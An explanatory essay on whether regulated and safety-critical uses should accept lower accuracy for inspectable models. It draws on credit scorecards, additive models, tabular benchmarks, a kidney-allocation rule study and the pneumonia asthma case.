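# Accepting lower capability for interpretability in regulated and safety-critical AI

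## What an inspectable model is and why a certifier might ask for one

Machine-learning models find patterns in past cases and use them to predict new ones. Some are short enough for a person to read in full. Others, including the neural networks behind today's chatbots, consist of billions of numbers that nobody can follow. For most purposes, buyers choose whichever model predicts best. But before a model helps fly an aircraft, advises a doctor or turns down a borrower, a regulator may want to know how it works, or at least why it gave a particular answer. Meeting that demand can mean using a model that performs worse. How much worse depends on the model, the task and the exact wording of the rule.

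### One refusal, two models

Take an application for a home equity line of credit, a loan secured on the borrower's house. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released about 10,000 anonymised applications of this kind for a public competition. Each has 23 facts about the applicant's credit history and a record of whether the applicant fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, used these data to build a scorecard, a model that adds up a fixed number of points for each of a few attributes. This is all of it:

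| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Months since last credit inquiry: −8 or less (a code for missing data) | −4 |
| Months since last credit inquiry: 0 or less | +2 |
| Share of revolving credit in use: 37% or less | −2 |
| External risk estimate: 70 or less | +2 |
| External risk estimate: 78 or less | +2 |
| Average age of accounts: 60 months or less | +2 |
| Accounts never delinquent: 85% or less | +2 |

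A second table converts the total into a risk of default, which is 8.0% at −4 points, 26.0% at 0, 58.6% at 4, and 85.1% at 8. Each additional two points roughly doubles the odds of default.

Suppose a lender checked the applicant's file this month, the applicant uses 60% of the available revolving credit, the external estimate is 68, the accounts average 50 months and 95% of them have never been in arrears. That makes 8 points, an 85.1% risk, and a refusal. The applicant can work out what would help. Paying the balances down to 37% of the limit, opening nothing new and waiting eleven months would take off six points, if the other lines stayed the same, and bring the risk to 41.4%. (That is still high, but about half the people in this data set defaulted.)

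A reader can also find things to question in the scorecard. In FICO's coding, −7 marks an applicant with no inquiries. Unless Liu and colleagues recoded it, −7 counts as "0 or less", so someone whose file no lender has checked gets the same two points as someone with a check this month. Four of the refused applicant's points come from the external risk estimate, which is a summary of other risk markers. The scorecard shows how much that estimate counts but not how it was calculated.

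The same application could instead go to an ensemble of decision trees. A tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number, and one tree is easy to read. XGBoost, a popular program, builds trees one after another, often hundreds of them, fitting each to the errors of those before it, and adds up their outputs. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, trained tree ensembles on the FICO applications and judged boosted trees and random forests too complex to visualise. The ensemble gives the applicant a probability. An analyst can rerun the model with altered inputs to learn what would have changed that result, but has to start again for the next applicant.

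The scorecard is an inspectable model, meaning that a qualified person can read and follow its complete decision rule. Researchers call such models "inherently interpretable". The ensemble is an opaque model, or "black box", because its rule is too large or tangled to read. Deep neural networks are also opaque. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) also applies "black box" to models that are merely secret, but secret models are better distinguished from opaque ones. By Rudin's account, COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, would be readable if its owner published it, whereas a large ensemble would remain unreadable even if every tree were published.

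With an opaque model, the refused applicant can get a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, in which the loan failed because income was below 40,000 and "character" was too low. Some of these methods fit a small, readable stand-in to the large model, but the stand-in can be unfaithful. Rudin points out that if it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%. It can also match the outputs for the wrong reasons. A rule based on race may reproduce the predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal record, because race correlates with both. A programmer looking for bugs can tolerate some of these errors, but they could lead an applicant to spend eleven months acting on the wrong reason.

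Chen and colleagues offer a milder case. A credit agency may praise a customer for using less than 30% of the available credit and also warn that having fewer than five open accounts looks risky. They treat the two notices as contradictory. The notices needn't conflict, since the share of credit in use and the number of accounts are separate inputs, but the customer still can't tell which matters more. A points table would show how much each one counts toward the score.

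### From points to curves

Seven lines are an extreme case. A generalized additive model replaces the fixed points with one curve per input and often adds a few terms for pairs of inputs:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i} f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

For a loan, $y$ is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 otherwise, so $E[y]$ is the probability of default. The function $g$ converts that probability to a scale on which the inputs' effects can be added, usually the logarithm of the odds. The constant $\beta_0$ is the starting level, $f_i$ is the curve for input $x_i$, and $f_{ij}$ is a surface for two inputs taken together.

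The analyst plots each curve as a line and each pair as a heatmap, as *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) describes, and adds up the values for the case at hand. In Chen and colleagues' model, the curve for the external risk estimate is a staircase with steps at 64, 71, 76 and 81. An estimate below 64 adds 1.799 points towards default, and an estimate of 81 or above subtracts 1.094. They also constrained the staircase so that a better estimate can never raise the predicted risk, which anyone can confirm from the plot.

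Without pairs of inputs, the model can't represent interactions such as heavy card use mattering more on a short credit history, and *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) notes that accuracy may suffer. But adding pairs soon gives a reader too much to inspect. The 23 FICO inputs make 253 possible pairs, and each pair's surface can have a complicated shape, which makes the model hard to interpret intuitively, according to *BAM* (2026). Designers therefore keep the few pairs that matter most and set the rest to zero. A credit analyst could read 23 curves and ten heatmaps in a day, but probably not 253 heatmaps. There is no natural cut-off, and Rudin accepts that what counts as interpretable varies by field.

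### What the reader gives up

The capability penalty is the performance a user loses by choosing the best inspectable model over the best model of any kind for the same task. On a single fixed task, this is a loss of accuracy, which researchers often measure in AUC. In credit scoring, AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). If the best model is an ensemble with an AUC of 0.80 and the best inspectable model is a scorecard with an AUC of 0.78, the penalty is 0.02.

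Part of this is the designer's choice. Rudin describes a training method that minimises

$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{size of the model}$$

where size is the number of conditions. Setting λ to 0.01 means giving up one percentage point of accuracy on the training data to make the model one condition shorter. Rudin also calls it a myth that such a sacrifice is always necessary, particularly for tabular data, meaning named columns of meaningful facts. Rossberg and colleagues report that the literature is split. On the FICO data Chen and colleagues found no loss at all, though that is one data set, and the measurements elsewhere vary.

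A large loss of accuracy would be harder to justify. In *Transparent AI*, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) compare a hypothetical diagnostic tool that errs in 2% of cases and explains nothing with a physician who errs in 15% and explains everything. They expect most people to hesitate to use the tool. They may be right, but the physician makes 130 more mistakes per thousand patients, and a patient who knew this might well hesitate to rely on the physician.

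The penalty can also be a loss of generality, which AUC doesn't measure. A loan scorecard only scores loans, while a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, can read the applicant's payslips, check them against the form, draft the refusal letter and answer the reply, along with thousands of tasks unrelated to credit. A lender restricted to inspectable models must build a separate one for each job or leave the job to staff. Even if its loan scoring is no worse, the lender might lose a great deal of capability in its other work, and that loss grows with each new generation of frontier models.

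### Approval in advance, duties on conduct, and what the rules ask for

Aviation authorities certify an aircraft design, including its software, before it carries passengers, and the US Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. These certifiers have to predict how a system will behave from what its maker submits, and tests cover only the situations somebody thought to test. Rudin cites a neural network for chest x-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on the images, which indicates the type of x-ray machine, not the patient's condition. Such a model could score well in tests on images from the same hospitals, then become less accurate once the equipment changed. If a model's rule is short enough, the certifier can check every case instead of a sample. The conditions of the FICO scorecard combine in only 72 ways, so an examiner could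 go through all of them in an afternoon.

Credit law in the United States mostly regulates conduct. A lender doesn't need approval for its scoring model, but it must explain a refusal to the applicant and is held accountable afterwards if it doesn't. Some financial models do need approval in advance, however. Banks supervised by the European Central Bank need its permission before they use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold against losses (ECB, 2025). A new section on machine learning in the ECB's guide to internal models is meant to ensure that such models are adequately explainable and that "their performance justifies their complexity", which leaves the bank to show that a complicated model is justified.

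"Explainable" is a slippery word in all of this. People use it for rules that ask for quite different things:

- An **inspection requirement** demands that the model's own workings be open to reading. The scorecard meets it and the ensemble can't.
- A **reasons requirement** demands that the affected person, or the user, be told why a particular output came about. The scorecard meets it easily. The ensemble may meet it with a post-hoc explanation, depending on how faithful the explanation has to be.
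- An **evidence requirement** demands proof of acceptable behaviour from tests, analysis or monitoring, whatever the model's form. The ensemble can pass. The scorecard can fail, since a rule that is easy to read may still predict badly.

Official definitions of explainability cover both inspection and reasons. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, collects several. American regulators define explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, which is close to inspection. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defines it as enabling people affected by an outcome to understand how it came about, which is a matter of reasons. Europe's data protection law, as Rudin reads it, requires an explanation but not an interpretable model, and leaves unclear whether the explanation must be accurate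 or complete.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, also confuses a duty to give reasons with a duty to open the model, though the first doesn't obviously entail the second. He wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that the inability to see inside models is "literally a legal blocker" in mortgage assessment, because the law requires those decisions to be explainable. By June 2026 he wanted a different requirement for frontier models. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory testing by outside parties, modelled on the American aviation regulator, with government power to block a release. This is a requirement for evidence, and an opaque model could satisfy it.

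Only an inspection requirement directly rules out opaque models, so whether anyone has to accept lower capability depends largely on the kind of rule. Rudin proposes an inspection requirement that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule would never reduce performance, but it doesn't address the harder case in which the interpretable model is somewhat worse. For that case, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let banks use complex models with limited explainability if the models perform better and the bank adds safeguards, with tighter limits where the model is used to set regulatory capital.

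### The bitter lesson and a possible shelter

According to a well-known argument, readable designs will lose in the end, whatever regulators prefer. Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviews 70 years of AI research in his two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* and concludes that general methods which exploit growing computing power beat methods with human knowledge built in, "and by a large margin". He attributes this to the steadily falling price of computation. In his account, building in human knowledge helps at first, but progress then stalls, and the breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search and learning instead. Massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, and Go followed the same pattern two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks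 displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

Sutton argues against building human knowledge into AI systems, not against readability, but his argument extends easily to readable models. A seven-line scorecard also has a structure imposed by people, who require that adding up seven conditions be enough. Cheaper computation helps find a better scorecard, and although the search is a hard mathematical problem, Liu and colleagues' program now gets good answers in minutes on a laptop. But seven lines limit what the scorecard can express, however much computation is available, whereas an opaque model can keep growing. Sutton's examples, however, are games, sounds and images, where more computation kept finding more structure. A table with 23 columns and 10,000 rows may contain little that a good additive model misses. The lesson is more threatening to inspectable designs where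 generality counts, because there they compete with a frontier model that improves every few months at no cost to the lender.

One reply is that regulated markets may protect inspectable designs from this competition. Where the law requires a readable rule, a more capable opaque model isn't a legal substitute, so makers of inspectable models would keep the customers, money and trained people they need to improve their designs. Even if the economics work, this protection depends on what the law requires. If it requires only reasons or evidence, an opaque model can qualify once its explanations or test results are good enough. In the 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries where explanations for decisions are "at a premium", the same industries where inspectable models would need this protection.

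## How much accuracy inspectable models lose on tabular data

Some researchers think inspectable models usually lose almost no accuracy on tabular data. One of them, the Duke University computer scientist Rudin, called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Their claim assumes that someone has already cleaned the data and built meaningful inputs. Under those conditions, according to Rudin, neural networks, boosted trees and random forests often do little better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, or a short list of if-then rules.

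Rudin came to this view while working on New York City's electricity grid, predicting manhole fires and explosions from dispatchers' trouble tickets and cable records going back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But power engineers could read the simpler models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models the team found were sparse. However, a team could also clean its data using a readable model and then deploy an opaque one, so the project is better evidence for reading models during development than for requiring readable models in use.

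Rudin's other main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. A list of three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts about as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1% of those entries, nearly three-quarters of the forms will contain at least one mistake. Tests on clean data leave out this source of error.

### Why a simple, accurate model may exist

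In a later essay, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin explains why simple models should do so well. Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests, argued in 2001 that accurate models generally have to be complex. He had also noticed that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. Rudin argues that this effect undermines his claim about complexity, because if there are many good models, some of them are probably simple.

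The Rashomon set is the collection of all models within a small margin of the best one:

$$R(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \,\}$$

Here $F$ is the class of models being considered, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. $L(f)$ is a model's loss (its error on the training data), $f^*$ is the model with the lowest loss, and $\epsilon$ is the margin. If the best model gets 20% of cases wrong and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model in $F$ that gets at most 21% wrong. An analyst can choose a fixed margin or make it a percentage of the lowest loss, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021).

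Noise tends to make this set of good models large. If two borrowers have identical files and only one later loses a job and defaults, no model that uses only the files can get both right. When a table contains many such pairs, a flexible model tends to fit accidents in the training data and then does worse on new cases. The analyst responds by restricting the model, and within the restricted class a larger share of the candidates perform about equally well. The good models can be pictured as a region in the space of all complex models. If that region is big enough, and every complex model has a close neighbour in some simpler class, at least one simple model will lie inside the region. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows that, under assumptions of this kind, one can prove that a simple, accurate model exists before anyone has found it.

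The proof applies only where its assumptions hold, and a model that counts as "simple" in the proof may still be unreadable. A low-degree polynomial is simpler than a high-degree one, but with 200 inputs nobody could follow either.

Even if an accurate inspectable model exists, it may be hard to find. CART, the standard tree-building program since 1984, picks one question at a time and never checks whether a different combination of questions would make a better tree. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin attributes the B to CART rather than to trees in general, since a more accurate tree of the same size may exist that CART doesn't find. Newer programs search for the best small tree directly and often finish within minutes. However, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 interpretable methods on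 216 real tabular datasets, found that the methods designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* gives a rule of thumb for judging whether the search is worth the trouble. If several very different algorithms perform similarly on the data, the Rashomon set is probably large, though this is only a correlation.

### What the comparisons found

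*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand, made more than 15 years earlier, that simple models often reached over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. The finding was a useful corrective at the time, but a lender would still consider a 10% loss of predictive power a trade-off.

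Researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp later compared readable and opaque models on nearly 100 classification datasets, covering subjects such as pricing, medical diagnosis, bankruptcy and purchasing. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reports that on almost 70% of them a readable model was no less accurate. The readable models were very simple, typically a few rules, a small tree or a short linear formula, which makes the result more impressive. On the other 30% or so, the readable models lost some accuracy, but the percentage doesn't measure how much. The researchers advise building the simple model first and using it as a benchmark for the opaque one. That seems right, because nobody can tell from the overall percentage whether a readable model will lose accuracy on a new dataset.

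Generalized additive models, which use curves instead of points, should narrow the gap further. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, published in *Business & Information Systems Engineering*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They found "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data. They tuned every model and ran 68,500 fits in all, so a badly configured competitor is unlikely to explain the result. The finding rules out the idea that only opaque models can be highly accurate, but additive models could still be less accurate on some of the 20 datasets.

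The loss of accuracy seems to depend heavily on whether the inputs interact. *BAM* includes results for the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used program that learns the curves of an additive model from boosted trees. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, EBM reaches an AUC of 0.928 without terms for pairs of inputs and 0.929 with them. On a diabetes dataset the figures are 0.829 and 0.831. But on a bicycle hire dataset, adding pairs halves the typical error, from 99.8 to 49.4. A plausible reason is that commuters hire bicycles at rush hour only on working days, whereas a model without pairs has to use the same daily curve for Tuesdays and Sundays. BAM's own model uses 15 contour maps, kept simple by allowing each only a single hill or valley, and its error on bicycle hire is 66.0. On Adult its AUC is only 0.912, so using simpler plots also loses some accuracy.

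According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly on small datasets, but lose performance where combinations of many inputs dominate. Interaction terms for pairs of inputs don't always capture these combinations.

In credit, the best-known test is FICO's 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, the source of the home equity data. The organisers asked entrants to build an opaque model and explain it. A team from Duke that included Rudin instead submitted the additive model that Chen and colleagues describe, which needed no separate explanation and lost no accuracy. INSEAD Knowledge mentions a similar result, in which a simple model of loan default was just under 1 percent less accurate than an equivalent black box. Credit files omit much of what causes households to fall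 behind on payments, so default is a noisy outcome to predict, and by Rudin's argument the accuracy gap should be small.

### One percentage point in money

Even a gap of 1% might matter to a large lender. A hypothetical lender has 100,000 applicants, of whom 5,000 would default if they got a loan. It refuses the 10,000 who look riskiest, earns $1,000 on each loan repaid, and loses $8,000 on each default.

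With an opaque model, the 10,000 refusals include 2,500 (50%) of the 5,000 future defaulters. With the best inspectable model, they include 2,450 (49%). The lender therefore makes 50 more bad loans, which cost it $400,000. Because it still refuses 10,000 people, it also turns away 50 more who would have repaid, and forgoes another $50,000. The total is $450,000, or $4.50 per application. This lowers the lender's profit on these loans by about 0.7%, from $67.5 million to $67.05 million.

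The lender could instead catch all 2,500 defaulters with the inspectable model by refusing more people. If one in eight of the applicants just above the cut-off would default, it must turn away 400 more of them to catch the missing 50. Wrong refusals are then 7,900 instead of 7,500, at a cost of $400,000, slightly less than before. But more of the burden falls on borrowers, since 400 more people who would have repaid don't get a loan.

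Most of the harm comes from errors that both models make. Even the opaque model wrongly refuses 7,500 people. If reading the inspectable model revealed one mistake that affected several hundred of them, correcting it could make up for the model's lower accuracy, though the lender can't know beforehand whether such a mistake exists.

### Kidneys: readable rules for most cases

A study of kidney allocation from October 2026 shows more precisely where an accuracy penalty arises. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States in 2023 were never transplanted. The organisation responsible for a kidney offers it to compatible patients in ranked order, and the kidney deteriorates while one transplant programme after another declines it. If the organisation expects difficulty placing the kidney, it can depart from the order, which may save the kidney but passes over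 patients with higher priority.

Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built a system to recommend one route or the other. From the records of 143,821 kidneys, they predicted whether one of the first 100 patients in the ranking would accept the organ, and kept 21,574 kidneys aside for the final test. They charged one unit for leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the normal sequence and half a unit for needlessly taking an easy one out. If $p$ is the chance of early acceptance, the expected costs are

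$$\text{stay in sequence: } 1 - p \qquad\qquad \text{leave the sequence: } 0.5\,p$$

Staying is the cheaper choice when $p$ is at least two-thirds.

Two sets of readable rules estimate $p$: a single decision tree built by CART, and 80 rules that a program selected from the trees of a random forest. The researchers calculated a 99% confidence interval for each rule from kidneys that were not used to create it. A rule settles a case only if its whole interval lies on one side of two-thirds. For example, the tree estimates a 3% to 7% chance of early acceptance for kidneys with a very poor donor score, scarring in more than 20% of their filtering units and damaged blood vessels, so these kidneys leave the sequence. If several of the 80 rules apply to a kidney, they must all lead to the same decision.

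The system follows the rules if both sets agree or if only one of them gives a clear answer. It defers the remaining kidneys, which in practice would mean asking a person. In the study, an opaque XGBoost model made those decisions. Pollack and colleagues then compared the average cost per kidney with the cost of using XGBoost for everything:

| How the rules came out | Share of kidneys | Cost with the rules | Cost with XGBoost | Increase |
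|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets give the same clear answer | 79.4% | 0.114 | 0.108 | 4.8% |
| Only the tree is clear | 7.8% | 0.287 | 0.224 | 28.0% |
| Only the forest rules are clear | 6.4% | 0.267 | 0.222 | 20.0% |
| Neither is clear, or they conflict | 6.5% | XGBoost decides | 0.202 | none |
| All kidneys | 100% | 0.143 | 0.131 | 9.1% |

Readable rules decided 93.5% of the cases, and the average penalty for errors rose by 9.1%. In the test set, that increase amounts to roughly 215 more hard-to-place kidneys left in the sequence and 70 more easy-to-place ones removed from it.

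About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys for which only one set of rules was clear. These kidneys are hard for any model. XGBoost got about 65% of them right, compared with 85% where both sets agreed. They are most common among organs of middling quality. Pollack and colleagues describe the cases with agreement as essentially free, which slightly understates their effect, since a 4.8% increase on four-fifths of the kidneys accounts for the other third of the extra cost.

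An organ organisation could act on the rules only when both sets agree. The overall cost would then be 3.1% above XGBoost's, but a person or an opaque model would have to decide on 20.6% of kidneys, up from 6.5%. Most of the penalty therefore comes from using readable rules for the last few difficult cases.

The 9.1% understates the rules' capability penalty because XGBoost decided some of the cases. The tree cost 15% more than XGBoost when used alone for every kidney, and logistic regression on five inputs cost 26% more. But the tree came from CART, whose shortcuts Rudin criticises, and the researchers didn't test an additive model, so a better inspectable model might have lost less. Accuracy ranged from 75.8% for logistic regression to 81.5% for XGBoost. By the rule of thumb above, a spread that wide suggests a smaller Rashomon set than in the New York data.

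The test set included 2,738 kidneys that had acceptable donor scores but were never transplanted. XGBoost flagged 2,079 of them for faster placement, and the readable system flagged 1,920, or 159 fewer. A flag doesn't guarantee a transplant, but some of those 159 might have gone to someone on the waiting list.

In return, a doctor can check the rules. Only 113 of them decide cases, and the researchers asked an AI agent based on GPT-6 to compare each with the medical literature. It recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight concern acute kidney injury. For example, one rule removes a kidney from the sequence if the donor's creatinine (a blood marker of poor kidney function) was very high, even if the overall donor score is good. Recent studies suggest that such kidneys can do well after transplantation. Physicians would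 have to confirm this, since the audit was exploratory and the agent chose its own literature. But if the agent is right, the rule copies an outdated habit, and the test counts this as success because it measures agreement with past decisions. XGBoost learned from the same records and may well have picked up the same habit in a form nobody can read. Part of its advantage could therefore come from reproducing past mistakes more closely.

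### Have tabular foundation models reopened the gap?

Until recently, the strongest opaque models for tabular data were ensembles of boosted trees. Since 2025, tabular foundation models have overtaken them on the main benchmarks. The best known is TabPFN, a neural network that the company Prior Labs trains in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables. Given a new table with outcomes filled in for only some rows, the network predicts the missing outcomes without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a version with 220 million parameters that accepts up to a million rows.

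*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that ranks these systems and older ones on 51 carefully chosen datasets. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A default random forest gets 1000 points, and a 400-point lead means that one model should beat the other about ten times out of eleven. EBM, the only additive model included, reached 1292 points after tuning. The top model had 1569, a lead that corresponds to winning about 83% of comparisons with EBM.

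The accuracy gap between inspectable models and the best models has probably widened. In September 2026, Prior Labs rated TabPFN-3.5 at 1866 and LightGBM, the best tuned tree ensemble in its table, at 1404. TabPFN-3, released four months earlier, is rated 1631. TabArena has continued to evaluate EBM (*Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, 2026), but Prior Labs' tables include no additive model. If EBM still had its 2025 rating, TabPFN-3.5 would beat it about 96% of the time. This is a rough guess, because ratings shift as new models are added.

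Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins but not by how much, so a model that leads by 0.001 of AUC on every dataset gets the same rating as one that leads by 0.1. Prior Labs also reports how much the error would fall, on average, if the user switched from a given model to the best one for each dataset. The reduction is 7.0% for TabPFN-3.5 and 16.4% for tuned LightGBM. But this measure exaggerates differences on nearly solved problems, because raising the AUC from 0.997 to 0.998 removes a third of the error, though few users would notice. Two such datasets, one on contaminated hazelnut spread and one on Polish bankruptcies, account for most of TabPFN-3.5's remaining shortfall against a rival, and on both the AUC exceeds 0.997.

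In the 2025 essay, Rudin wrote that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on a multitude of noisy problems, "because they can't". TabPFN's record suggests that this is too strong as a claim about which models rank highest, but it may still be true of how much accuracy they add. If the outcome is mostly noise, the best model can beat the others nearly every time by only a small margin. To settle this, someone would need to publish the AUCs of tuned additive models and TabPFN-3.5 on each dataset, for outcomes such as default and hospital readmission.

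The standard benchmark, TabArena, also differs from regulated practice in how it splits data. It splits each table at random, but a lender trains on last year's borrowers and scores next year's, and a hospital may buy a model trained on other hospitals' patients. On a harder benchmark, Prior Labs found that heavily tuned conventional neural networks still led on data split by time or by group, and on large tables. TabPFN-3.5 matched them on tables of up to 100,000 rows. All of these leading models are opaque, so the results don't favor inspectable models, but they suggest that TabPFN's lead on random splits overstates what a lender would gain from it.

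Foundation models might also help build inspectable models. GAMformer, which *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes as the first foundation model for additive models, produces all the curves in a single pass. The user can plot and check them like any others, even though they come from an opaque network. The method in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) fits one linear formula for the whole table to a foundation model's predictions, then corrects it for each new case using the training rows that the foundation model treats as similar. An applicant could read the resulting formula, but an examiner could not read the complete decision rule, because the correction changes from case to case and the choice of similar rows comes from the opaque network. This might satisfy a reasons requirement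 but probably not an inspection requirement.

Whether plain TabPFN is suitable also depends on the kind of rule. In simulations, *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found such models broadly competitive with older methods at identifying which inputs matter. But if a rule calls for an inspectable formula or explicit coefficients, identifying those inputs doesn't help meet it, and the older models can still be the better choice.

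### Why images, text and control are different

Rudin's argument relies on noise and meaningful columns, and images usually have neither. A photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair, so models can keep improving until they are almost never wrong. That leaves no large collection of equally good models, and less reason to expect a simple one among the best. A single pixel also means nothing to a reader. Rudin accepts that enormously complex networks dominate vision and language for this reason. She maintained in 2018 that designers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy, but a person still can't follow a network with some readable parts from start to finish, as they could a simple rule.

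Text is similar, although transparent models can do best when their inputs are meaningful. *Model interpretability enhances domain generalization in the case of textual complexity modeling* compares 291 models that estimate how difficult a text is, including ChatGPT. On kinds of text that weren't in the training data, transparent models with interpretable inputs did best. Those inputs came from research on what makes reading hard for people, so the researchers had in effect turned each text into a row of meaningful columns. That is possible for grading text, but nobody has a comparable set of columns for writing it, and an interpretable model is likely to lose far more performance there.

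When a model controls a machine, its errors can also build up. A controller that turns an aircraft slightly too late has to make its next decision from a worse position, so a loss of precision that would be trivial in a single prediction can grow over thousands of steps. A scorecard's errors don't build up this way, because misjudging one applicant has no effect on the next applicant's file.

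## The pneumonia risk model: what inspection found and how often inspection works

The accuracy lost by using a readable model is fairly easy to measure, but the benefit of reading it is harder to quantify. The best-known evidence for that benefit is a story from the mid-1990s, when researchers decided against using a neural network on pneumonia patients because they had noticed an error in a different, readable model.

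Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, and some of those patients could have recovered at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, a team centred on the University of Pittsburgh, wanted to predict each patient's risk of dying so doctors could admit the high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics. For *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), they trained eight models on the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. All of these patients had been in hospital, where about 11% died. The records covered 46 facts, such as age, breathing rate, blood test results and whether the patient had asthma.

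One of the eight methods produced if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives a typical rule, that a patient younger than 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level is at low risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on one of the project's datasets, the method also learned a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Caruana had worked on the original project.

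The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without it, they would have been in much greater danger, so a doctor who used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had lowered their death rate.

The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same mistake about asthma from the same records. They could have fixed that, for instance by retraining the network without the asthma patients, but they were more worried about errors they hadn't found. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive extra care, and if the network had learned to treat pregnancy as a sign of safety, it would recommend sending them home too. So the team used logistic regression. It had also made the mistake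 about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one number.

### How much accuracy the team gave up

Caruana and colleagues describe a wide gap on one dataset, where the network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. These figures match the results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), where the network reached 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774 with 1,601 training cases. That study covered 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, and its models predicted severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as death.

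But 0.774 is a poor score even for logistic regression, which had reached 0.829 with half as many training cases. Cooper and colleagues suspected that the way they chose the model's inputs caused the low score. The rule-based model scored 0.851, not significantly different from the network's score. If its rules count as readable, the loss in capability was about 0.01 rather than 0.09.

The models performed even more similarly on the inpatient records. In the 1997 comparison, Cooper and colleagues used each model to select the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of them had died. When about 30% of the patients were selected, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died, whichever model was used. The researchers estimated that proving a difference between logistic regression and one of the other models would require at least 27,000 patients, and more than two million for some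 comparisons.

Small differences can still be worth a lot of money in a disease this common. In 2005, Cooper and colleagues calculated that cutting admissions from American emergency departments by one percentage point would save about $89 million a year, in 1994 dollars. Doctors had admitted 59.2% of the test patients and the network would have admitted 42.6%, a difference worth nearly $1.5 billion a year nationally. But a readable model might also have achieved much of that saving over doctors. The estimate also depends on 132 patients whom doctors had treated in hospital but the network would have sent home. Cooper and colleagues assumed that these patients would have done just as well at home, an assumption that was wrong for the asthma patients in the earlier records.

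### Why a test on new patients couldn't reveal the error

Researchers normally check a model on held-out data, meaning cases they kept out of training. The held-out pneumonia patients had been in the same hospitals and had received the same care. If $x$ is everything in a patient's record on arrival, the models estimated the first of these quantities, while a doctor deciding whom to send home needs the second:

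$$P(\text{death} \mid x,\ \text{usual hospital care}) \qquad\qquad P(\text{death} \mid x,\ \text{sent home})$$

For a healthy 25-year-old with a mild infection, the two are probably almost equal. For someone with asthma they are far apart.

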